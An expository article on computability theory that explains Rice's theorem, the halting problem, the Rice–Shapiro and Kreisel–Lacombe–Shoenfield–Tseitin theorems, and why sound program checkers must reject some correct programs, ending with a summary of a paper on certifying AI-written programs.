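# Rice's theorem and its extensions to interactive and randomized systems: which properties of a program's behaviour can be decided

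## Programs, behaviour and what it means to decide a question

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. In 1953, the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Many of these properties matter in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* mentions whether a program always returns an output and whether it correctly computes a particular function, such as addition. The theorem builds on work of the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others first defined "algorithm" precisely.

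### Turing machines and the numbering of programs

Most people now learn Turing's version of that meaning. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or carrying one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a finite table of rules that determines everything it does. Each rule takes the current state and the scanned symbol, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In modern definitions, the machine stops when it reaches a special halting state, and the contents of the tape are then its output.

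A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that these two idealisations keep the definition from being too narrow, since no function should count as uncomputable merely for lack of memory or time. They also make negative results strong, because if a machine with unlimited tape and time cannot do something, no computer anyone builds can do it either.

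Giving a Turing machine extra tapes, a two-dimensional tape or a larger alphabet does not change which functions are computable, and neither does switching to an ordinary programming language. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can compute. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step method" is an informal idea, but nobody has found a counterexample. Because of the thesis, we can describe programs in a proof without writing out a table of rules.

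A table of rules is a finite piece of text, and Turing showed how to turn it into a number. He wrote the rules using six letters and a semicolon, then replaced these seven signs with the digits 1 to 7. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, leave it blank, move right and go to state 2" becomes ;DADDRDAA and then 731335311. Any other coding would work as well. Numbering programs puts them all in a single list and lets a program take another program's number, or its own, as input. Turing also constructed a universal machine, which takes any program's number and an input, and runs that program on that input. The interpreter of a modern programming language does the same job.

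### Behaviour as a partial function

Consider a program that receives a number n and tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a number whose square is n. On input 9 it outputs 3. On input 10 it runs forever. Such a program computes a partial function, meaning a function that may have a value at some inputs and none at others. A function with a value at every input is total. (The usual terminology is a little awkward here, since total functions also count as partial ones.)

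A careful programmer would add a test to stop the search once the squares exceed n. Some languages guarantee that every program halts on every input, but each of them leaves out some computable function. Suppose the programs of such a language are listed as g0, g1, g2 and so on, and consider the function whose value at x is the output of gx on input x, plus 1. It can be computed by finding gx in the list, running it on x and adding 1. But no program in the language computes it, because if gj did, its output on input j would equal that same output plus 1.

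In a language that allows programs to run forever, the same construction leads to no contradiction. The program that computes "the output of program x on x, plus 1" has some number j, and it never halts on input j. A language that can express every algorithm must therefore contain programs that never halt.

A program's behaviour is the partial function it computes, so two programs behave alike if they halt on the same inputs and give the same output for each. Infinitely many programs share each behaviour, because one can always pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again.

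### Semantic and syntactic properties

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on behaviour, so that programs with the same behaviour either all have it or all lack it. Logicians also call such a property extensional, and they call the set of code numbers of the programs that have it an index set. A syntactic property concerns the program's text.

"Answers every input" is a semantic property, while "contains a loop" is syntactic. A program that goes round a loop ten times behaves identically to one with the same ten steps written out in a row, but only the first contains a loop. Similarly, "outputs 0 on every input" is semantic, whereas "has fewer than 100 states", an example from Keller's *Notes on Effective Computability* (2006), is syntactic, because any machine with fewer than 100 states behaves identically to some machine with 100 or more. Anyone can check a syntactic property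 of this sort by reading the program's text. Sometimes the text also settles a semantic question. A program with no loops, backward jumps or calls to itself must halt on every input. But many programs with loops also halt on every input, so the absence of these features is sufficient for halting but not necessary.

Whether a property is semantic depends on how behaviour is defined. Keller defines a machine's behaviour as the set of inputs it accepts, which treats rejecting an input and running forever on it as the same. Under that definition, "halts on every input" is not a semantic property, because a machine that rejects an input and one that runs forever on it can accept exactly the same inputs. The property is semantic if behaviour is instead defined as the partial function the machine computes, which is undefined on inputs where the machine never answers.

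### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A question such as "is n prime?" has infinitely many cases, one for each n. It is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct yes or no in every case. Primality is decidable, since an algorithm can check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides n.

A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm eventually outputs yes in every yes case and never outputs yes in a no case. In a no case the algorithm may run forever, so someone waiting for the result cannot tell a no from a yes that needs more time. Textbooks call the set of yes cases "computably enumerable" because an algorithm can also print them one after another.

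Emil Post connected the two ideas in 1944 by showing that a question is decidable if both it and its negation are semi-decidable. A program can decide such a question by alternating single steps of the two semi-decision algorithms. Every case is either a yes or a no, so one algorithm must eventually halt, and which one halts gives the answer.

All these terms describe one method for infinitely many cases. Keller points out that the unsolvability of the halting problem, the question whether a given program stops on a given input, is not a difficulty about any specific machine. Take the program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Either it stops or it does not, so one of the two one-line programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer. The question is therefore trivially decidable for this single program, even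 if we don't know which answer is right. A question about programs is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for all of them, so the term does not apply to an individual program.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is undecidable. The standard proof supposes the contrary and derives a contradiction. Let H be a program that takes any program p and any input x, and always stops, with yes if p halts on x and with no if p runs forever on x. Then anyone can write the following program q, with H as a subroutine:

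```
q, on input p:
    run H on program p and input p
    if the result is yes, loop forever
    if the result is no, halt
```

So q halts on input p exactly when p runs forever on its own number. Since q is also a program with a number, we can run q on its own number. If q halts, then H returned no, and because H is always right, q does not halt. If q runs forever, then H, which always stops, must have returned yes, so q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

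This is a diagonal argument. It uses an infinite grid with a row for each program and a column for each input, where each cell records whether the program halts or runs forever on that input. The diagonal shows what each program does when given its own number as input. The program q reverses every entry on the diagonal, so its row differs from the row of every program p in column p. The row for q would therefore be missing from a grid that has a row for every program, which is a contradiction.

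The argument assumes nothing about how H works, so it applies however sophisticated H is. It is also constructive, because given any checker that always returns yes or no, one can write down the q that it gets wrong. A different checker may classify that q correctly, but there will be another q that it gets wrong.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the proof there. Turing designed his machines to print digits forever, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and the name comes from Martin Davis, who used it in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that no algorithm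 can determine whether a program ever prints a given symbol, a question equivalent to the halting problem.

Halting is still semi-decidable, because we can run p on x and output yes if it stops. The negation, "p never halts on x", is not semi-decidable, because if it were, Post's side-by-side method would decide halting. Keller also proves this directly. Suppose some program L halts on input p exactly when p runs forever on its own number. Then L, run on its own number, halts exactly when it runs forever, which is a contradiction.

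Some failures to halt are easy to detect. If a machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same tape contents, head position and state, it will repeat the same steps forever, and an observer who keeps a record will notice. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the obstacle is computation that neither halts nor repeats. They describe a program that searches for pairs of twin primes and prints a digit for each pair. If there were only finitely many pairs, the program would keep checking larger numbers forever after finding the last one, without repeating a configuration or printing another digit.

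### Reduction

Once one question is known to be undecidable, others can be proved undecidable by reduction, without a new diagonal argument. A reduction of question A to question B is a computable translation that turns each case of A into a case of B with the same answer. If B were decidable, A would be too, because one could translate each case of A and decide the result. So if A is undecidable, B is as well. The same holds for semi-decidability. The direction is easy to get wrong, because proving a new question undecidable requires translating the known undecidable question into the new one.

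No algorithm can decide whether a program halts when it starts on a blank tape. Keller warns his students not to dismiss this question as a special case of the halting problem, since a special case of an undecidable question may well be decidable. The proof translates any program p and input x into a new program p′ that first puts x on the tape and then proceeds exactly as p does. Started on a blank tape, p′ halts if and only if p halts on x. An algorithm for the blank-tape question would therefore settle the halting problem, so none exists. The translation only writes the text of p′ and never runs it, so it finishes quickly even if p′ would run forever.

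### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the quantifiers ("there is" and "for all") needed in front of a decidable condition to state them. Here the decidable condition is "p halts on x within s steps", which one can check by running p on x for s steps.

"p halts on x" means that there is a number s such that p halts on x within s steps. The single "there is" puts the question in Sigma-1, the level that contains exactly the semi-decidable questions. "p never halts on x" means that for all s, p does not halt on x within s steps. The single "for all" puts this question in Pi-1, which contains the negations of Sigma-1 questions. "p halts on every input" needs two quantifiers, because for every x there must be an s, and a "for all" followed by a "there is" gives Pi-2. Negation swaps the quantifiers, so "p runs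 forever on some input" is in Sigma-2. Higher levels add further alternations, and decidable questions belong to every level.

| Question about a program p | Form | Level | Is yes semi-decidable? | Is no semi-decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does p halt on x? | there is an s | Sigma-1 | yes | no |
| Does p never halt on x? | for all s | Pi-1 | no | yes |
| Does p halt on every input? | for all x there is an s | Pi-2 | no | no |

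The last row needs two reductions, both in Keller's notes. They start from the question of whether p runs forever on its own number, which is not semi-decidable. The first uses a program that, on input n, runs p on p's number for n steps, then loops forever if p has halted and halts otherwise. This program halts on every input exactly when p never halts on its own number, so "halts on every input" is not semi-decidable. The second uses a program that ignores its input and runs p on p's number. This program fails to halt on some input exactly when p runs forever on its own number, so the negation is not semi-decidable either.

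Deciding whether a program halts on every input is as hard as answering any Pi-2 question, which asks whether for every n there is a k that meets some decidable condition. For any such question, we can write a program that on input n searches for a suitable k. The program halts on every input exactly when the answer is yes. Even a machine that could look up correct answers to the halting problem could not decide for all programs whether they halt on every input.

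Turing's central theorem of 1936 concerned a question at the same level, namely whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. This question is strictly harder than the halting problem, so, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, its undecidability alone is a weaker result than the undecidability of the halting problem.

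## Rice's theorem: statement, proof and scope

Rice's theorem shows that every nontrivial question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, without needing a separate reduction for each question. Rice worked it out in a 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, under Paul Rosenbloom. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, described each program by the set of numbers it can output and proved that no algorithm decides any nontrivial property of such sets.

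His own argument used semi-decidability. He showed that if a semi-decidable property holds for at least one of these sets, it also holds for the set of all natural numbers. Suppose some nontrivial property were decidable. Then it and its negation would both be semi-decidable, and each would hold for at least one set, so the set of all natural numbers would both have the property and lack it, which is impossible. Rice also conjectured exactly which properties are semi-decidable. Other logicians later proved the conjecture, and according to *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020), the result is usually called the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

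### The exact statement

Textbooks now state the theorem for partial functions. Write φₑ for the partial function that program number e computes, and treat a property P as the set of numbers of the programs that have it. P is nontrivial if it contains at least one program number and omits at least one. P is semantic if it meets this condition for all m and n:

if φₘ = φₙ, then P contains both m and n or neither.

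The equation φₘ = φₙ means that the two programs behave alike. Rice's theorem is that no nontrivial semantic property is decidable.

The only decidable semantic properties are the one that every program has ("computes some partial function") and the one that no program has ("solves the halting problem"). Every other semantic property is undecidable, including whether a program halts on input 0, whether it gives the same output for all inputs, and whether it behaves like a fixed program known to be correct.

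### Proof from the halting problem

The usual proof is a reduction. *Rice's Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2024), a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, divides it into two cases. Suppose that an algorithm D decides a nontrivial semantic property P, and let the silent program be one that runs forever on every input.

In the first case the silent program lacks P. Since P is nontrivial, some program q has it. For any program p and input x, write the following program t:

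```
t, on input y:
    run p on x and discard the result
    run q on y and output the result
```

If p halts on x, then t reaches its second line for any y and computes the same function as q, so t has P. If p runs forever on x, then t never reaches its second line for any y, so it behaves like the silent program and lacks P. Running D on t would therefore determine whether p halts on x. Since no algorithm can do that for every p and x, D cannot exist.

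In the second case, the silent program has P, so we choose a q that lacks P and write t the same way. Then t lacks P if p halts on x and has P if p runs forever, so D would again solve the halting problem.

The proof requires P to be semantic. The programs t and q differ in their text, and D must return the same result for both only because P depends solely on behaviour.

If the property is "prints 7 on some input", the silent program lacks it, so we are in the first case, and q can be the program that prints 7 on every input. Then t runs p on x and then prints 7. It prints 7 on some input exactly when p halts on x, so no algorithm can decide which programs print 7 on some input.

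The property "never prints 7" belongs to the second case, because the silent program has it. With the same q, t never prints 7 exactly when p runs forever on x. Since "p runs forever on x" is not semi-decidable, "never prints 7" is not semi-decidable either. Likewise, any nontrivial semantic property that the silent program has is not semi-decidable, which Rice listed as a corollary in his paper.

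*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a version of the proof that avoids the two cases. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is also undecidable and asks whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. For each equation, the proof applies D to two programs, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and subtracts one result from the other. The difference is 1 if the equation has a solution and 0 otherwise.

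A pair of programs could have this effect if both search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program that has P, and the second like a program that lacks it. If there is no solution, both are silent, so D must return the same result for both, and we need not know which result that is. The proof assistant Rocq, which checks formal proofs line by line, has verified the theorem with no unproved assumptions.

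### Proof from the recursion theorem

The second standard proof builds a program that runs D on its own text and then behaves so that D's answer is wrong. Such a program exists by the recursion theorem, which Kleene proved in 1938. In Hartley Rogers's form of the theorem, for any algorithm h that always stops and turns every program into a program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like h(e).

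This seems odd at first because, as the LessWrong explainer *Rice's theorem* points out, one would expect some edit to change the behaviour of every program. But if h adds a last step that increases the output by 1, for example, the silent program behaves as before because it never reaches that step.

The proof of the recursion theorem is short. For each number x, let d(x) be the number of this program:

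```
d(x), on input y:
    run program x on input x
    if it halts with result r, run program r on y
```

Finding d(x) only requires writing out these lines with x filled in, so it always finishes, even if program x never halts on x. Some program m takes x, finds d(x) and applies h to it. Let e be d(m).

On input y, program e first runs m on m, which returns h(d(m)) = h(e). It then runs h(e) on y. So e behaves the same as h(e) on every input, as the theorem requires.

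To derive Rice's theorem, suppose again that D decides P, and choose a program a that has P and a program b that lacks it. Let h(x) be b if D returns yes on x, and a if D returns no. By the recursion theorem, some program e behaves like h(e). If e has P, then e behaves like b, which lacks P. If e lacks P, then e behaves like a, which has P. Both cases are impossible because P is semantic.

For the property "prints 7 on some input", e is a program that first runs D on its own number. Then e prints 0 on every input if D returns yes, and 7 if D returns no. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) identifies three ingredients in the construction: a way to run either of two given programs, a way to choose between them, and a way for a program to use its own code.

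For any given checker, this argument produces a program that the checker fails to classify correctly, as the diagonal argument about halting does. The reduction relies on the halting problem, but this argument does not.

### Programming systems where the theorem holds

Neither proof depends on the details of Turing machines. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) states the theorem for every acceptable programming system. A system is acceptable if algorithms can translate its programs into Turing machines, and Turing machines into its programs, without changing their behaviour. Register machines qualify, as do ordinary programming languages if we ignore memory limits.

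The theorem carries over because of the second translation. If we had a decider for a nontrivial semantic property of programs in the new system, we could decide the same property for a Turing machine by translating the machine into the new system and running the decider on the result. Rice's theorem for Turing machines rules this out.

Rogers found an equivalent definition, which *Computability in partial combinatory algebras* (2019) also gives. The acceptable systems are exactly those with a universal program and an algorithm for fixing inputs. Such an algorithm takes a two-input program and a value for the first input, and writes a program with that value built in. Writing t in the first proof requires this algorithm to build in p and x, and the universal program to run p.

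In any acceptable system, every behaviour belongs to infinitely many programs. Friedberg (1958), in *Three Theorems on Recursive Enumeration*, constructed a list of programs in which every computable partial function appears exactly once, together with a method for running any program on the list. Such a list is now called a Friedberg numbering.

Friedberg worked through an ordinary list of programs and made each entry in a new list copy one of them. He did not need an algorithm that recognises equivalent programs, because he compared only the finite amount of output produced so far. When an earlier program seemed to be producing the same output, he abandoned the copy. He later gave each abandoned entry extra values that no other entry had, so that it stayed different from the rest.

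Rice's theorem fails for a Friedberg numbering, which lists exactly one program for each partial computable function. *Index Sets and Universal Numberings* (Jain, Stephan and Teutsch, 2009) gives the simplest example, the property of producing no output on any input. This property is semantic and nontrivial, but only one program on the list has it, so an algorithm can decide it by comparing a program's number with that program's number. An algorithm can also decide whether two programs behave identically, because they do so only if their numbers are the same. *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems* (Moelius, 2012) includes a proof that equivalence is decidable only in Friedberg numberings and in systems that algorithms can translate into one and back.

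This does not help with ordinary software, because applying the comparison to a Python program requires first finding the program's counterpart in the Friedberg numbering. No algorithm can do that for every program, since it could then be used to decide whether an arbitrary Python program is silent.

Some semantic questions also remain undecidable in every system that includes all computable partial functions. Jain and colleagues show this for the question of whether two programs ever give different outputs on the same input. Suppose an algorithm could decide it. Let K be an undecidable set whose members a program can list, and let program i, on input x, search the list for x and output its position. To test whether x is in K, we could then search for a program j that halts on x and never disagrees with i. If x is in K, j must output x's position in the list, so checking whether x appears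 at the position j outputs would decide K.

### What the theorem does not cover

Rice's theorem concerns one kind of question, asked about every program in an acceptable system. The table lists some questions outside its scope.

| Question | Why Rice's theorem does not apply | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Does p have exactly 15 states? | It concerns the text | yes |
| Does p ever move its head left when it starts on a blank tape? | It concerns the steps of the run | yes |
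| Does p halt on x within 1,000 steps? | It depends on speed | yes |
| Do p and r accept at least k inputs in common? | It concerns a pair of programs | no |
| Does one particular program halt on 0? | It has a single case | yes |

A question outside the theorem's scope can still be undecidable. Hadzilacos notes that this is true of the question about common inputs, but the proof needs more than a direct appeal to Rice's theorem. Questions about the steps of a run may be decidable or undecidable. The one about moving left is decidable because, until the head moves left, every square ahead of it is blank. What the machine does next then depends only on its state and the symbol under its head. There are finitely many combinations of these, so after a known number of steps one of them must have repeated, and from then on the machine repeats the same cycle.

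Rice's theorem leaves open the possibility of establishing how a particular program behaves, though people sometimes read it as ruling this out. Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise warns that the theorem does not make the question undecidable for any particular function. For example, programmers can prove that a given sorting program sorts. They can also write in a restricted style that makes such proofs routine, and an algorithm may be able to decide the property for all programs in that style.

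In his 1953 paper, Rice showed that the properties of programs' output sets are undecidable even when the programs halt on every input. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that, on input n, runs p on x for n steps, then prints 7 if p has halted and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, and it prints 7 on some input exactly when p halts on x.

The theorem also does not rule out checkers that may abstain. A checker could run p on x for a million steps, return "halts" if p has halted, and return "unknown" otherwise. This checker always stops and is never wrong. The self-referential program e causes no contradiction, because a checker that returns "unknown" makes no prediction for e to falsify. A programmer who settles one of the unknown cases by hand can add the answer to the checker, but other unknown cases will always remain.

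### Properties that depend on how a program computes

Running time is not a semantic property, since a fast sorting program and a slow one compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not directly apply to it. In 2008, Andrea Asperti extended the theorem to sets of programs he called complexity cliques. If such a set contains a program, it also contains every program that computes the same function with the same rate of growth in running time or memory use. Asperti proved that no nontrivial complexity clique is decidable.

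In 2019, Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen weakened the requirement that a property be semantic. If programs a and b behave differently, any set that contains every program equivalent to a and no program equivalent to b is undecidable, regardless of which other programs it contains. For ordinary behaviour, the proof is almost the same as before. It uses the recursion theorem to construct a program that behaves like b if it is in the set and like a if it is not.

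The set of programs that halt when given their own number as input is an example. It is not semantic, because two programs with the same behaviour have different numbers, and both programs may halt on one of those numbers but not on the other. It is still undecidable, because it contains every program that outputs 1 on all inputs and no silent program.

Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang combined the two approaches in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (2022; first presented in 2021). They defined "behaviour" as any description that assigns a function to each program, such as its running time on each input, together with a rule for when two descriptions count as the same. They proved the recursion theorem and the stronger form of Rice's theorem for all descriptions that meet two conditions. Roughly, an algorithm must be able to build a computed value into a program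 without changing the description, and there must be an interpreter that runs every program without changing its description.

They apply this to sorting. Insertion sort takes time proportional to n² on a list of length n, while merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. The set of programs that sort in time proportional to n log n contains every program equivalent to merge sort, in both output and growth rate, and none equivalent to insertion sort, so no algorithm can decide whether a given program belongs to it. The generalised recursion theorem also rules out an optimiser that changes the growth rate of every program's running time, even if it may also change what the programs compute.

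These results depend on the model of computation. Single-tape Turing machines have an interpreter that preserves growth rates, but Baldan and colleagues report that machines with several tapes seem not to have one. Some descriptions, such as the number of different variables a program uses during a run, fail the conditions altogether.

Where the conditions do hold, even very simple programs can have undecidable properties. Baldan and colleagues considered flow charts whose only instructions set a variable to zero, copy a variable, add 1 to a variable, or test for equality. They proved that these charts can compute everything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide, for every such chart, whether a variable is always constant at a given point or whether execution can reach that point. Optimising compilers try to determine both.

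### Why sound checkers refuse good programs

The stronger form of the theorem also limits checkers that over-approximate a property, meaning that they accept every program that has it and possibly some that don't (false positives). Baldan and colleagues proved that every decidable over-approximation of a nontrivial property includes infinitely many false positives.

A sound checker for "never prints 7" that always stops and either approves or refuses must refuse some program that prints 0 on all inputs. Since it is sound, it refuses every program that prints 7 on some input, including every program that prints 7 on all inputs. If it also approved every program that prints 0 on all inputs, the set of refused programs would contain every program with one behaviour and none with another, so it would be undecidable. But we can decide whether a program is in this set by running the checker.

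The same reasoning works for every other behaviour, so a refusal alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. The checker also refuses infinitely many programs with each behaviour. If it refused only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions, and the corrected checker would contradict the theorem.

The checker could approve the one-line program that prints 0 and refuse only convoluted programs that nobody would write. The theorem does not show how often a checker refuses good programs in practice.

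A checker that always stops must also consider more than behaviour, unless it approves every program or none. If its verdicts depended on behaviour alone, the approved programs would form a decidable semantic property, and Rice's theorem allows only those two cases. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) extends this point to abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that replaces exact behaviour with a simpler approximation. Suppose the approximation enlarges the set of inputs on which a program halts, and the enlarged set depends only on the original one. A single algorithm can decide membership in these enlarged sets, for all programs and inputs, only if every enlarged set contains all inputs.

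The proof fixes an input x and considers the property that a program's enlarged set contains x. This property is semantic, and any program that halts on every input has it. By Rice's theorem, the property is decidable only if every program has it, and the same holds for each x. An analysis that always stops and conveys any information must therefore sometimes treat two programs with the same behaviour differently, so a programmer can sometimes get a rejected program approved by rewriting it without changing what it computes.

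## Which properties can be confirmed by running a program

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always stops with the right yes or no, but it doesn't rule out one that confirms only one of the two answers. To confirm that a program prints 7 on some input, we can run it on input 0 for one step, then on inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, then on inputs 0, 1 and 2 for three steps each, and so on. If the program ever prints 7, this procedure will eventually detect it. No procedure can confirm "never prints 7" for every program of which it is true, as the proof of Rice's theorem showed.

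An algorithm can confirm that a program has a property if the property is semi-decidable, and that the program lacks it if the negation is semi-decidable. Rice's theorem implies that a nontrivial semantic property and its negation cannot both be semi-decidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, which Rice conjectured in 1953, identifies exactly which semantic properties are semi-decidable.

### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

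A finite table is a finite list of inputs with an output for each, such as "7 on input 3, and 0 on input 5". A program matches a table if it gives the listed output on every listed input, whatever it does elsewhere. *The Rice-Shapiro theorem in Computable Topology* (2017) states the theorem for the sets that programs can list. For partial functions it takes this form:

A semantic property P is semi-decidable if and only if some algorithm lists finite tables of inputs and outputs such that a program has P exactly when it matches at least one of them.

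For "prints 7 on some input", the tables are "7 on input 0", "7 on input 1" and so on.

One direction is easy to prove. Given such a list, we can confirm that a program has P by running it on the inputs in each table, a few steps at a time, until its outputs match one of the tables.

For the other direction, suppose that P is semantic and semi-decidable. The proof first shows that extra answers never remove P. Let program a have P, and let b give the same output as a wherever a answers, and possibly answer further inputs. Suppose b lacked P. For any program p and input x, write this program:

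```
t, on input y:
    alternate single steps of two tasks:
        run a on y
        run p on x, then run b on y
    output the first result that either task produces
```

If p runs forever on x, only the task running a can produce output, so t behaves like a and has P. If p halts on x, t produces the same outputs as b on every input, so it lacks P. The algorithm that confirms P could therefore confirm, for every p and x, that p runs forever on x whenever it does. No algorithm can do this, so b has P.

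Next, the proof shows that finitely many of a's answers are enough. Suppose that no program has P if it answers only finitely many inputs and agrees with a on them. Now write t differently:

```
t, on input y:
    run p on x for y steps
    if p has halted, loop forever
    otherwise run a on y
```

If p runs forever on x, then t again behaves like a and has P. If p halts after m steps, t can answer only inputs below m, so by assumption it lacks P. Confirming that t has P would therefore also confirm that p runs forever on x. No program can confirm this for every p and x, so the assumption is false.

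We can now produce the list of finite tables. For each finite table, we write a program that gives the listed outputs and loops forever on all other inputs. We run the algorithm that confirms P on all these programs in parallel, and list a table when the algorithm confirms P for its program. Any program that matches a listed table has P, because extra answers never remove P. Conversely, if a program has P, finitely many of its answers are enough to guarantee P, so it matches a listed table.

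Rice's theorem follows. Every program's behaviour is the silent program's behaviour with zero or more answers added. So if P and its negation were both semi-decidable, every program would have whichever of the two the silent program has.

### Eight properties sorted

The theorem implies that running a program cannot confirm that it has a property if further outputs could make the property false, or if the property depends on infinitely many outputs. The same test applied to the property's negation shows whether running the program can confirm that it lacks the property.

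| Property of a program | Yes confirmable? | No confirmable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on input 0 | yes | no | One output settles a yes |
| Prints 7 on some input | yes | no | One output settles a yes |
| Halts on at least ten inputs | yes | no | Ten outputs settle a yes |
| Never prints 7 | no | yes | One output settles a no |
| Gives the same output wherever it answers | no | yes | Two outputs settle a no |
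| Halts on every input | no | no | A yes needs infinitely many outputs, and further outputs can overturn a no |
| Prints 7 on exactly one input | no | no | Another 7 can overturn a yes, and a first 7 can overturn a no |
| Correctly adds any two numbers | no | no | A yes needs infinitely many outputs, and a missing answer may still arrive |

In the last row, a no cannot always be confirmed by running the program. A single incorrect sum proves that a program does not add correctly, but a program that runs forever on 2 + 2 also fails to add correctly, and no finite test can show that it will never answer. If we require only that the program never give a wrong sum, every no can be confirmed, but a program that never answers meets the requirement.

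### Programs known to answer every input

Many of these difficulties come from programs that may never answer. If we know that a program answers every input, some nontrivial properties become decidable. For example, we can decide whether it outputs 7 on input 3 by running it on 3. We can also decide whether it outputs 7 when given its own output on 0, by running it on 0 and then running it again on the result.

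A program is total if it answers every input. In the late 1950s Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, proved what is now called the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem. Suppose an algorithm D correctly decides a semantic property for every total program, though it may do anything on other programs. Then for every total program a there is a number k such that D gives the same answer for every total program that agrees with a on the inputs below k.

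No algorithm can decide whether a total program always outputs an even number. However many even outputs the program has given, another total program gives the same outputs and then an odd one. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide whether a total program always gives the same output, or whether it behaves like a given total program.

The proof uses the recursion theorem twice, to write programs that run D on their own text. Suppose D returns yes on a; the argument for no is the same. For any k, consider this program:

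```
r, on input y:
    if y < k, output what a outputs on y
    run D on r for y steps
    if D has returned yes, output 0
    otherwise output what a outputs on y
```

If D never returned yes on r, then r would behave like a, and D would have to return yes on it. So D does return yes, and from some input onwards r outputs only 0. Hence some total program agrees with a below k, has the same verdict, and outputs 0 on all but finitely many inputs. Call such a program eventually zero. An algorithm can list one eventually zero program for each behaviour of this kind, which makes the following search possible:

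```
e, on input y:
    run D on e for y steps
    if D has not returned yes, output what a outputs on y
    otherwise let k be the number of steps D took
    search for an eventually zero program that agrees with a
        below k and on which D returns no
    output what that program outputs on y
```

As before, D must return yes on e, after some number of steps k. Suppose D returned no on a total program that agreed with a below k. By the argument about r, D would also return no on some eventually zero program that agreed with a below k, so the search would succeed. Then e would behave like the program found by the search, although D returns yes on e and no on that program. This is impossible because D is right about both, so this k has the required property.

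### What a program's text adds

These theorems compare what a checker can confirm when it has a program's text with what it can confirm without the text, by running the program and seeing the results. A checker with the text can also run the program, so it might be able to confirm more.

For partial functions, having a program's text does not let us confirm more properties than running the program does. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) states the Rice–Shapiro theorem in this form, saying that the properties semi-decidable from a program's text are exactly those semi-decidable from its values alone. For total programs, the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem gives the same result for decidable properties.

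In 1958 Friedberg found a property of total programs that can be confirmed from a program's text but not from its outputs alone. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, give a version for programs that output only 0s and 1s. Such a program has the property if it always outputs 0, or if its first 1 comes on input n and some program shorter than log₂ n − 1 bits produces n zeros followed by a 1.

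Suppose we have the text of a program k bits long. We run it on the first 2^(k+2) inputs. If the first 1 appears on input n, we search for a short enough program that produces the same n zeros and 1, and confirm the property if we find one. If only 0s appear, we can confirm the property at once, because if a 1 comes later, on some input n, then log₂ n − 1 is at least k + 1, and the given program is itself short enough.

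Without the program's text, no number of 0s in the output is enough to confirm the property. There are too few short programs to put the first 1 in every possible place, so however many 0s we see, some program outputs that many and still lacks the property.

The procedure used the program's text only to run it and to measure its length. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that, in general, a property can be confirmed from a program's text if and only if it can be confirmed from the program's outputs and any upper bound on the length of the shortest program that produces them. That shortest length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of the outputs. Such a bound can be used to compute a finite list of programs, at least one of which has the same behaviour as the original, and they showed that this list is as useful as the text for confirming properties. They also found an exception among tasks that produce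 a more complicated result than a yes.

Reading code can still be useful. The result applies only to semantic properties and to procedures that confirm every program that has the property. A checker that confirms only some of these programs can read a one-line program that prints 0 and confirm that it never prints 7, which no amount of running could establish. The result also does not cover speed.

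### Three rules for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies the same ideas to programs that an AI assistant writes and a gatekeeper must either allow or refuse. The gatekeeper can read each program and run it for as long as it likes. Programs can perform a forbidden act, publish values one after another, and return an answer. There are three separate rules:

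- Safety: when started on input 0, the program never performs the forbidden act.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually returns an answer on every input.

A rulebook is a finite set of instructions for checking certificates. Given a program and a proposed certificate, the check always stops and either accepts or rejects the certificate. For example, a certificate that a program breaks the safety rule can be the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden act. There is no limit on the length of a certificate or on how long it takes to find one.

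Rulebooks of this kind describe exactly the semi-decidable sets. We can confirm that a rulebook covers a program by trying every certificate. Conversely, any algorithm that confirms membership of a set yields a rulebook in which a program's certificate is the number of steps the algorithm takes to return yes on it.

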